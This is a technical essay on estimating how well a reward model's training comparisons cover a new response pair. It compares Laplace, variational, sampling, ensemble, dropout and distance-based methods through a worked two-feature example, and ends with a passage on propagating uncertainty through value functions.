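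This prior variance only approximates the spread before training, because the gradients come from the trained network. The gradient for each of the matrices $A$ and $B$ contains the other as a factor, so at the prior mean, where both are zero, every gradient vanishes and the linearised reward doesn't vary. Linearising at the trained weights avoids this, but it lets the comparisons influence both variances. To measure the actual prior spread, a developer can draw adapters from the prior, score both responses under each draw, and calculate how much the gap varies.

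Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. This suits their aim of better-calibrated predictions and needs no validation set. It is a poor choice for the information gain, which then measures the labels' effect relative to a prior that the labels helped to set. In the two-feature example with evenly split labels, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as $\lambda$ grows, because a weight of zero predicts those labels best. At $\lambda = 100$, the gain for $(1,0)$ has fallen from 1.20 to 0.05, and the posterior variance for $(0,1)$ has fallen to 0.01, although no comparison concerned termination clauses. It is safer to fix $\lambda$ before training and report the gains for several values.

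Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the method to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* by using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. After ordinary training of a 70-million-parameter model, they obtained a Gaussian for each response's reward and used it to penalise uncertain responses in best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. The information gain instead requires the variance of the difference between two responses' rewards, and the curvature must also be computed from differences. Code written for classification typically sums curvature over individual texts, so features shared by the two responses no longer cancel. Suppose both summaries in each of the 40 pairs mentioned a termination clause and differed only in formality. The comparisons would contain no information about the clause, but summing the curvature response by response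 would give $(0,1)$ a gain of 1.24.

Laplace-LoRA takes a lot of compute and memory to run. It needs the gradient $J$ for every new input, so users must backpropagate through the model at test time (*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, 2025). Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian adapters on question-answering tasks in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* and found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Its results also varied between datasets. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that small training sets gave poor curvature estimates in their active-learning experiment. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons may have less trouble estimating curvature, but it would still need as much memory.

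### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference finds an approximate posterior by optimisation. One picks a family of distributions $q$ and adjusts its parameters until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. The mean-field version gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean and a variance to learn. Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

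The first term is high when $q$ favours weights that make the annotators' choices probable, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Each training step draws weights from $q$, computes the loss on a batch of comparisons and adjusts the means and variances by gradient descent.

*BLoB* (2024) applies this to language models by placing independent Gaussians on the entries of $A$ and keeping point values for $B$. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this corresponds to a degenerate Gaussian over the full weight matrix. It is degenerate because changes to the matrix that $B$ cannot produce have zero variance.

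Mean-field inference makes a characteristic error when features occur together. Change the two-feature example so that, in all 40 news pairs, the more formal summary is also the one that mentions a termination clause. Every feature difference is now $(1,1)$. With evenly split labels, each comparison again has a logistic weight of 0.25, and the posterior precision matrix is

$$\Sigma_n^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

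The comparisons determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. A diagonal Gaussian can't represent this. The one that maximizes the ELBO gives each weight a variance of $1/11$, the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the precision matrix. This is the variance each weight would have if the other were known exactly.

| Feature difference | Prior variance | Exact posterior variance | Exact gain (nats) | Mean-field variance | Mean-field gain (nats) |
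|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.095 | 1.52 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 1.20 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.20 |

The last row compares a formal summary that leaves out the clause with an informal one that includes it. No comparison provides information about the gap between them, so its exact variance stays at the prior value of 2. The mean-field posterior gives a variance of 0.18 and a gain of 1.20, which makes a prediction that comes from the prior look constrained by data. All three rows have the same mean-field gain, so no threshold on it could separate them. Keeping only the diagonal of a Laplace Hessian gives the same numbers as the mean-field posterior.

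A diagonal approximation is harmless only if the weights are nearly uncorrelated under the posterior. Rotating the features can achieve this for a small head. In the example, the new features would be the sum and difference of the old two, and the diagonal approximation would then be exact. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead gives the variational distribution a more flexible shape with a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation. It still models the layers independently and leaves the extension to RLHF for future work.

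Implementations often weight the KL term by a factor $\beta$. When each step uses $b$ of the $n$ comparisons, $\beta = b/n$ gives the two terms the correct relative weight. A smaller value has the same effect as counting every comparison several times. At a tenth of the correct value, the 40 comparisons in the original example would count as 400, and the gain for $(1,0)$ would rise from 1.20 to 2.31 nats.

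Mean-field inference has an explicit prior, usually a standard Gaussian, and needs far less memory than Laplace-LoRA. For a nonlinear network, however, the gain has to be estimated from samples, by drawing weights from the prior and from $q$, scoring both responses under each draw, and comparing the variance of the score gap under the two distributions. Samplawski and colleagues use 10 posterior samples per prediction, each of which requires a full pass through the network. With 10 draws from each distribution and roughly Gaussian gaps, sampling error alone would give the gain a standard error of about 0.35 nats. Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 100 draws from each.

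They also test the method from *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, which adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. This avoids variational training, but a single tolerance sets the spread for the whole adapter. The result doesn't record which directions the comparisons covered, so it can't be used to compute an information gain.

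### Sampling as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior without assuming it is Gaussian. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, gives a point in parameter space a random push and follows its path in many small gradient steps. It then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that makes the visited points follow the posterior over a long run. The method works with any differentiable prior. To estimate the gain, one also samples from the prior, computes the gap under both sets of samples and compares the entropies. A long enough run would recover the exact variances in the table above, including the 2 in the last row, up to the small error of the Gaussian approximation.

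Each of those small steps needs a gradient over all the comparisons. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) report running times for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They trained small reward networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, for simulated robots on 60 queries chosen one after another. Sampling only the last layer took 780 minutes on average, because the chain needed a thousand or more steps after each new label. A Laplace approximation took 355 minutes, and their method took 12.

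For a large reward model, sampling makes most sense as a reference for checking methods that need less compute. If the feature vectors are stored, computing a gradient for the linear head doesn't require running the language model, so a developer can sample the head's posterior once and check the Laplace variances against it. Accurate sampling does not correct a poor prior, though, and the prior matters most far from the training data.

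### Filtering in a small subspace

PreferenceEKF, the method that took 12 minutes, saves time by never going back to old comparisons. It uses an extended Kalman filter to maintain a Gaussian estimate of the network weights. The filter treats each annotator's choice as a measurement and corrects the estimate after each one by linearising the measurement model around the current estimate.

To keep the covariance matrix small, Zhou and Biyik confine the weights to a subspace of 200 dimensions. They first train the network on eight labelled pairs for 420 gradient steps, save 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. The weights are then restricted to $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where the columns of $A$ are those directions and $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot. The prior on $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.07 in every direction.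 Because the filter stores a full covariance for $z$, it avoids the mean-field error within the subspace, and the linearised gain is available after every label.

Some of its settings distort that gain, however. The filter assumes label noise with a fixed variance of 0.07, but a yes-or-no label has variance $w = p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even comparison. With one measurement per comparison, each label adds $w^2/0.07$ to the precision along its direction, whereas the Laplace Hessian adds $w$. An even comparison therefore adds 0.89 instead of 0.25, and forty of them would bring the precision in the two-feature example to 36.7 and the gain to 1.80. For pairs that the model already ranks with more than about 92 percent confidence, the filter adds too little precision.

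The filter also adds 0.0001 to every variance before each update, which slowly discounts old labels. In a direction the comparisons give no information about, the variance would grow from 0.07 to 0.076 over 60 queries, giving a gain of −0.04. Over 62,000 comparisons, it would reach 6.3, giving a gain of −2.2. A fair baseline would be the same filter run for the same number of steps without labels.

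How the subspace is built matters more. If the initial training pairs in the linear example differ only in formality, gradient descent moves only the formality weight, so the snapshots contain no direction for termination clauses. The variance for $(0,1)$ is then zero both before the first query and after the last. Someone looking at posterior variance alone would see complete certainty, and the gain would be undefined. Zhou and Biyik also tested random directions, which matched or outperformed the trained ones once the subspace was large enough. Random directions are better for detecting extrapolation because they don't depend on what the first few pairs covered. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that whether the approach works for reward models as large as language models is an open question.

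### A learned confidence over preferences

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the distribution on the preference probability instead of the weights. Its variational in-context reward model takes example comparisons as input along with the prompt and response, so users can change its standards without retraining it. For each response, the model returns a utility and a confidence score. The posterior for a pair with utilities $u$ and $u'$ is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with mean $\mu = \sigma(u - u')$. Its concentration $\tau$ rises with both confidence scores, which makes the distribution narrower.

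Training uses a weighted ELBO with a uniform prior on the preference probability, written $\pi$ here. For $N$ example comparisons, the loss on a pair is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log \pi] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the KL penalty. The model needs no covariance matrix and no repeated sampling, and the drop in entropy from the uniform prior to the Beta posterior has a closed form.

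That entropy drop doesn't measure how much the training data determined a prediction. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on any one pair is lowest at $\tau^* = 2 + N/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on the pair. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and one example, the optimal concentration is 12, and the entropy drop is 1.49 nats for every pair with a consistent label. Split labels move the optimal mean to 0.5 but leave the concentration at 12. If $\tau$ is lower for leases than for news, the difference comes from how the network fits and extrapolates a constant target. It could still correlate with training-data coverage, but the objective doesn't ensure that it does.

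The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent as Hong and colleagues increased the number of examples in its prompt from 1 to 64. This makes the model useful for someone who already has a few comparisons of lease summaries to give it. Finding out whether such comparisons are needed still requires a posterior over parameters or functions.

### Choosing which part to treat as uncertain

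The posterior should cover every parameter that the comparisons trained. Suppose a developer trains adapters on comparisons of news summaries, then computes a posterior for the final layer only. The calculation treats the features as fixed, even though the comparisons helped shape them. If training made the features insensitive to termination clauses, two lease summaries that differ only in that clause would have nearly identical features. The difference between their rewards would then have a tiny variance under both prior and posterior, which would not reflect how much the network's treatment of such clauses could have varied.

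If the language model stayed frozen, a linear head with the full weighted Hessian is the natural first choice. It has an explicit prior, keeps all correlations between weights and gives the gain without sampling. Its main weakness is that the features may not separate inputs the data cover from inputs they don't. Suppose the pretrained network represents a termination clause only as more formal wording. A lease pair that differs in the clause then has the feature difference $(1,0)$ and a gain of 1.20. An adapter could learn to distinguish clauses from formal wording, adding a second component to the gradient difference. If that component has a prior variance of 1 and never varied in the news pairs, the gain is only 0.30, as for $(1,1)$ in the original example.

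For reward models with trained adapters, Laplace-LoRA detects extrapolation better than mean-field inference because it retains some correlations within each layer. If there isn't enough memory for it, a full covariance over a few hundred random directions is a reasonable substitute, although it misses anything outside those directions. Mean-field posteriors are the easiest to scale, but their gains need an extra check. A developer can pick two properties that always occurred together in the training pairs and write a new pair in which one response has the first property and the other has the second. If the gain is as high for this pair as for an ordinary training pair, the approximation has lost the correlation that should have triggered the flag.

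## Ensembles, dropout and other substitutes for a posterior

Most developers who want uncertainty estimates from a reward model don't compute a posterior. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant approach for reward models, and Hahami and colleagues treat an ensemble's variance as an approximation to the posterior variance. The quality of that approximation depends on what makes the ensemble's members differ.

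### Starting values and resampled data

Developers usually give each ensemble member its own random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training pairs. Some also bootstrap the data, training each member on a same-sized sample drawn with replacement from the original comparisons. In the two-feature example, these sources of variation affect different weights.

Suppose each member draws its starting weights $\theta^0$ from the prior, and a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta^0\rVert^2$ added to the summed loss pulls its weights back towards $\theta^0$. The 40 evenly split comparisons add a precision of 10 along formality, so the formality weight ends at about one eleventh of its starting value, and its variance across members is 1/121. No comparison affects the clause weight, so it keeps its starting value and its variance of 1. With bootstrapping, the number of labels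 favouring the formal summary also varies between members, with a variance of 10. This adds 10/121 to the variance of the formality weight, bringing it to 11/121, or 1/11, which equals the posterior variance.

| How the members differ | Variance for (1, 0) | Variance for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.091 | 1 |
| Starting values only, with the penalty | 0.008 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped data only, all starting at zero | 0.083 | 0 |
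| Starting values and bootstrapped data | 0.091 | 1 |

Without bootstrapping, the members agree too closely where they have data, and the information gain for $(1,0)$ doubles from 1.20 to 2.40 nats. That error is tolerable for detecting extrapolation, since $(0,1)$ still has a gain of zero. Bootstrapping alone is much worse, because every member's weight on the termination clause is zero, so the ensemble has no spread there. Ordinary weight decay also removes this spread, even when the members start with different weights, because it pulls weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values.

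Bootstrapping also stops working when annotators agree. If all 40 annotators prefer the formal summary, every resampled set is identical, and the variance comes out at 0.08 instead of 0.29. One remedy is to redraw each label from the fitted model's probabilities, which restores roughly the right variance.

### Members that share a language model

Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so the members of an ensemble often share one language model and differ only in some of their parameters. *RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 small heads, each with two layers of 128 units, on one frozen language model, and another of eight members, each with its own low-rank adapter and linear head. The 20 heads can differ in how they use the frozen model's features, but they all receive the same features, so they all miss any distinction that the pretrained network misses. Adapters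 can change the features, though they all start from the same pretrained weights.

Only separate pretraining runs vary the pretrained weights, but they are by far the most expensive source of diversity, and few developers can repeat pretraining just to estimate uncertainty. The members of even a large ensemble may therefore share blind spots. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others which found that reward model ensembles can share failure modes.

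No method in *RewardUQ* won consistently on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. When training started from generic Qwen 3 models, the adapter ensemble did better than the methods that keep the language model fixed. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The scores are higher for confident correct rankings, but they don't test whether disagreement among ensemble members reflects a lack of data.

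### Anchoring and centring

*RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a loss that adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss $L$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[L(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\big\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^0\big\rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{\theta_k}(x_i,y_i^+)+r_{\theta_k}(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $K$ is the number of members and $m$ is the number of parameters in each. The $\lambda$ term anchors each member to its own starting point $\theta_k^0$, which preserves diversity. The $\gamma$ term is the centring penalty, which keeps the members' reward levels aligned. This penalty is unnecessary when the gap is computed within each member before taking the variance across members.

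The anchor represents the prior that produced the starting values only if its strength $\lambda$ matches their variance $s^2$, which means $\lambda = m/(2ns^2)$. On 1,024 features, a head like *RewardUQ*'s has about $m = 148{,}000$ parameters, most with a starting variance near 0.0017. With $n = 62{,}000$ comparisons, $\lambda$ would have to be about 700. *RewardUQ* tried 0, 0.1 and 1, and selected 0 for two of its ten base models. It selected $\lambda$ by performance on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where anchoring matters least.

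A weak anchor is a problem when comparisons are few. It does little harm where they are plentiful, and a weight that no comparison affects stays at its starting value. But if only two pairs differ in some feature and their labels conflict, half of all bootstrapped sets that draw two pairs from them will contain the same label twice. The feature's weight can then grow far beyond what the prior allows, and the ensemble's spread may be larger after training than before. *RewardUQ* limits this by training every head on the same data for only one pass.

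### Randomised prior functions

Another way to give an ensemble a prior is to build it into the members' outputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that bootstrapping has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. They proposed adding a random network $p_k$ to each member and never training it:

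$$r_k(x,y) = f_{\theta_k}(x,y) + p_k(x,y).$$

Training changes only $f_{\theta_k}$. Where there are data, $f_{\theta_k}$ learns to compensate for $p_k$'s contribution, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere the training loss does not require this compensation, and the random networks keep the predictions apart. In a linear head this is the same as anchoring. If $p_k$ has weights $a_k$ and the total weights are $w_k = \theta_k + a_k$, then a penalty on $\lVert\theta_k\rVert^2$ is a penalty on $\lVert w_k - a_k\rVert^2$. Osband and colleagues proved that their method is efficient with linear representations, and supported its use in nonlinear networks with illustrations and experiments.

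*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark on synthetic data, found that randomised priors were crucial for improving an ensemble's joint predictions, which concern several inputs at once. Joint predictions matter for reward models because the variance of the gap between two scores depends on how the scores vary together. But the benchmark drew its prior functions from the same process that generated the data, which nobody can do for human preferences. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2023) designed the prior networks to be as diverse as possible instead of drawing them at random, and reported better sample efficiency on control and exploration tasks.

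More diversity helps exploration, but it also changes the scale of the information gain. If the prior variance in the two-feature example rises from 1 to 9, the gain for $(1,0)$ rises from 1.20 to 2.26 nats, while the gain for $(0,1)$ remains zero. A threshold on the gain therefore has to be chosen again when the prior scale changes.

### Prior variance from an untrained ensemble

With either method, the untrained ensemble is a sample from the prior. Before training, a developer scores both responses with every member and takes the variance of the score gaps across members as $v_0$. The same calculation after training gives $v_n$, and the gain is $\tfrac12\ln(v_0/v_n)$ as before. Developers therefore need to save the starting weights or the random seeds that produced them.

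Low-rank adaptation normally initializes the matrix $B$ to zero, so an untrained adapter leaves the language model unchanged. Untrained ensemble members then differ only in their linear heads, and $v_0$ omits all the variation that the adapters could introduce. Training may increase the spread and produce a negative gain unrelated to the data. Drawing $B$ at random and anchoring it to the drawn values would give the adapters a usable prior.

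Ensembles are also small samples. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71 percent for five members, 53 percent for eight and 32 percent for 20. Reducing it to 10 percent takes 201 members. If the gaps are roughly Gaussian and $v_0$ and $v_n$ come from separate sets of five networks, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.57 nats. About one in seven gaps that training did not affect would have an estimated gain above 0.6, half the value for $(1,0)$.

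Using the same members before and after training removes much of this error where it matters most. With anchoring, the clause weight in the two-feature example never moves, so each member's value stays the same and the estimated gain is exactly zero, even if the five values are unrepresentative. For $(1,0)$, the starting and final weights are only weakly related, and the standard error stays above 0.5 nats. A five-member ensemble can therefore identify some gaps that training didn't change, but it can't rank well-covered gaps by how well the data cover them.

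### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout obtains an ensemble from a single network. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero during training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping it on during prediction, scoring the same input many times with different values zeroed, and treating the spread of the scores as approximate Bayesian uncertainty.

The size of that spread depends on the trained weights and the dropout rate, and neither keeps a record of how much data there was. For dropout at rate $p$ on the features of a linear head, with the same mask for both responses, the variance of the gap is

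$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \theta_j^2 d_j^2.$$

In the two-feature example both trained weights are zero, so the dropout variance is zero for every pair, including $(0,1)$. If all 40 annotators had preferred the formal summary, the formality weight would be 2.65. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance would then be 0.78 for $(1,0)$ and still zero for $(0,1)$, which is the reverse of the correct order. With 400 unanimous comparisons, the weight grows to about 4.5 and the dropout variance to 2.2, while the posterior variance falls from 0.29 to 0.18. Dropout in several layers of a deep network behaves less simply, but the masks still don't become less random as data accumulate.

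*RewardUQ* tests dropout on the implicit reward of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method skips the separate reward model and trains a language model $\pi_\theta$ on the comparisons directly. The trained policy then defines a reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to it. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. *RewardUQ* puts dropout just before the layer that predicts the next token and computes the reward under 20 masks. From generic Qwen 3 models, this did better on RewardBench than the methods with a fixed language model.

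That result doesn't make the spread a posterior. Before DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit gap is zero without dropout. Applying dropout to the policy alone makes the gaps vary, but only because the masks disturb the policy's word predictions. This variance could be used as $v_0$, but it would measure how sensitive the language model is to missing features, not the range of reward functions that were plausible before training.

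### Reward models that predict their own variance

Some reward models output a distribution for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) of Lou and colleagues predicts such a distribution for the ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines the attributes into a single reward with a weighted sum. Lou and colleagues trained it in two ways on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of such ratings. Maximum likelihood adjusts $\mu$ and $s$ to make the observed ratings probable. Attribute regression draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating.

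Under likelihood training, the best $s^2$ for a given type of response is the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean. If half the ratings are 2 and half are 4, it equals 1, whether there are 40 ratings or 40,000. Lou and colleagues show that the gradient in attribute regression instead always shrinks $s$, for every training input, and they found values of about 0.01 in practice. If each input had its own separate $s$, small gradient steps would raise $1/s^2$ by a constant amount per update, much as each observation adds precision to a posterior. In a real network, inputs share parameters, so $s$ can shrink for leases while the network trains only on news. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for their uncertainty experiments.

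Lou and colleagues tested their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) on arithmetic prompts such as 233 × 6124, reasoning that language models handle numbers poorly and that random numbers are unlikely to appear in training data. The predicted variances were much larger than on familiar prompts, and an ensemble of three URMs also disagreed more on the arithmetic. But the appendix lists only three prompts of each kind, and the familiar ones were chosen from the training data because their scores were consistent. Inputs with consistent scores should have a low predicted variance even if the model can't detect gaps in its training data. The arithmetic answers were also bare numbers, while the familiar responses were sentences, so the test can't show whether the higher uncertainty came from a lack of data or from the unusual format.

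Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn a distribution from ordinary comparisons. Their model (PURM) averages the logistic function over the predicted gap:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(g)\big], \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu-\mu',\; s^2+s'^2\big).$$

Training narrows the distributions on pairs that the model ranks correctly and widens them on the others, because a smaller variance makes the label more probable when the predicted ranking is right and less probable when it is wrong. Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. They don't use $s$ itself because a wide distribution may still lie far from all others.

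One test of PURM compared average overlap on RewardBench's chat prompts with average overlap on five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM gave higher uncertainty on all five than on the chat prompts, while an ensemble of five reward models gave similar uncertainty on every dataset. PURM was only slightly less accurate on RewardBench, at 84.2 percent against 84.8 percent for the ensemble's mean reward.

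This is better evidence than three multiplications, but overlap also rises when the mean rewards are close. Two distributions with the same mean and width overlap completely, even if thousands of comparisons have shown that the responses are equally good. Mean rewards for different prompts also contain arbitrary constants. The ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues measured the spread of individual rewards. Any offsets between the five members add the same variance to every response and can hide differences between datasets.

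The two-feature example tests more directly whether likelihood training can make $s$ measure lack of data. When the means are equal, PURM predicts a preference probability of one half for any variance, so the 40 evenly split comparisons provide no information about $s$, and adding more evenly split comparisons wouldn't help. If 30 of the 40 annotators preferred the formal summary, the labels would fit either a mean gap of 1.1 with no variance or a gap of about 1.8 with a standard deviation of 2. *RewardUQ* explains that Gaussian noise in the reward only smooths the logistic curve, so it is hard to distinguish from a smaller gap using the labels. Collecting ten times as many comparisons with the same split wouldn't change the best-fitting values, whereas a posterior would become narrower.

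No training summary contained the termination clause, so a linear output for $\log s$ never learns a weight for it. A learned variance may correlate with unfamiliarity, as it did in both experiments, but the training objective does not require it to. Lou and colleagues' ensemble is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs when it measures disagreement between the members' rewards. Their other measure, the largest variance that any member predicts, has the same weakness as a single URM.

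### Distance and prediction error

It is also possible to check whether an input resembles the training data without any distribution over rewards. Mahalanobis distance does this with feature vectors. If the training responses have mean feature vector $m$ and covariance $C$, the squared distance of a new response is

$$M(z)^2 = (z-m)^\top C^{-1}(z-m).$$

A difference counts for more in a direction where the training responses varied little. The formula doesn't include the labels or which responses annotators compared. Suppose half the training prompts concern contracts, and both summaries of every contract mention the termination clause. A new summary that mentions the clause then lies one standard deviation from the mean along that feature, which is ordinary. But no pair differed in whether it mentioned the clause, so the gap $(0,1)$ still has a gain of zero.

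The opposite error occurs when annotators have judged only news. Two lease summaries may both be far from the training data because they are full of legal vocabulary. If they differ only in formality, the vocabulary cancels from the gap, which has a gain of 1.20, but the distance would still flag both summaries.

Random network distillation detects unfamiliar inputs by prediction error. A fixed random network assigns a vector to every input, and a second network learns to predict these vectors on familiar inputs. Its error tends to be larger elsewhere. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the error as a bonus for exploring new states. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn it into a penalty for best-of-n selection. In place of a random network, they use a hidden layer $T$ of the frozen reward model, and they train a small predictor $P$ on responses that the policy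 generates for a set of prompts. The method, which they call caution, picks the response with the highest

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512 candidates, both in percent.

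| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. It worked less well when the predictor was trained to match a random network instead of the reward model's features, and accuracy at 512 candidates then never exceeded 74.9 percent. Full-sized predictors had about half the error of lightweight ones but gave lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the full-sized predictors predicting even unfamiliar features well. They also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n selection in a simplified linear setting.

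On the two harder benchmarks, prediction error worked better without the reward. Low error means that a response resembles the policy's usual output on GSM8K, and that alone was a better guide than a reward model that had stopped being useful. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Resemblance to typical output evidently helped a lot on these tasks, but it doesn't show how well the reward model learned its scores, because the predictor never uses preference labels or the reward model's training pairs. If developers retrained only the final layer on ten comparisons instead of a million, the hidden layer and every penalty would stay the same.

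Familiarity scores are still useful alongside the information gain because they respond to distance from the data, which the gain of a linear head does not. If the training summaries have formality values of 0 and 1 in equal numbers, a summary with a value of 30 lies 59 standard deviations from their mean, and a developer who saw this would have reason not to rely on the gain of 1.20 alone.

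## Value models, where uncertainty travels back from later states

A chess program may have recorded the same opening position in ten thousand games and still have a very uncertain estimate of its value, because that value depends on the positions that follow. If the policy under evaluation plays a sixth move that appears in no recorded game, the estimate for the opening depends on positions that are not in the data. A count of visits measures only how well the data cover the opening itself.

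The Bellman equation expresses this dependence. For a policy $\pi$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the next state is certain, and the errors in the immediate reward and the next value are independent, the variances add:

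$$\mathrm{Var}[Q(s,a)] = \mathrm{Var}[r(s,a)] + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')].$$

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and every value has a prior variance of 1. The next value then contributes 0.81 of the prior variance at $s$, and the immediate reward contributes the other 0.19. Thousands of visits to $s$ reduce the variance of the immediate reward to 0.01, but no visit continued into $s'$ with the policy's action $a'$, so the next value keeps its variance of 1. The posterior variance of the value at $s$ is therefore $0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82$. The information gain is $\tfrac12\ln(1/0.82) = 0.10$ nats for the value at $s$ and 1.47 nats for the immediate reward.

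The effect fades with distance at a rate that depends on the discount. If the unvisited state is ten steps ahead and the rewards along the way are known almost exactly, the variance falls to 0.12 and the gain rises to 1.05 nats. With a discount of 0.99, the variance ten steps back would still be 0.82.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, extended this calculation to uncertain transitions. In its discounted form, their equation is

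$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,u(s',a').$$

The local uncertainty $\nu$ covers the immediate reward and the transition probabilities $P$. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved, for the undiscounted case, that the solution $u$ is never smaller than the posterior variance of the value. The proof requires a fixed policy, mean rewards within a known range, and an environment in which the agent can't return to a state within an episode. Any task of limited length meets the last condition if the same state at different time steps counts as different states.

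If the prior variance is exact, substituting the upper bound $u$ for the posterior variance understates the gain, so the check raises too many flags rather than too few. The bound can be loose. Suppose that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to an unvisited state with known probability 0.1 and otherwise to states whose values are known. The unvisited state's value has a weight of 0.1 in $Q(s,a)$, so it contributes $0.81 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0081$ to the variance. The equation gives $0.81 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, ten times as much. Uncertain transitions make the bound looser still, because $\nu$ multiplies their uncertainty by the square of the largest possible value.

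The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations would overstate the uncertainty over many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that earns one reward with an action that starts a chain of ten rewards, each with a tenth of the variance. After the same number of trials, the two totals are equally uncertain. Adding the standard deviations instead would make the chain appear $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as the single reward.

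O'Donoghue and colleagues used $u$ to decide which actions to explore in 57 Atari games. Median performance rose from 79 to 126 percent of an expert human's score when they accumulated the uncertainty signal over many steps before each update. They acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The higher scores also don't show that the variances were accurate.

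### Rewards that share their weights

Independence is a poor assumption for rewards from a learned reward model, since every score depends on the same weights. In the example with a variance of 0.82, perfectly correlated errors would give a variance of 1.00 and perfect negative correlation would give 0.64, so the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.22 nats. The discrepancy grows over many steps.

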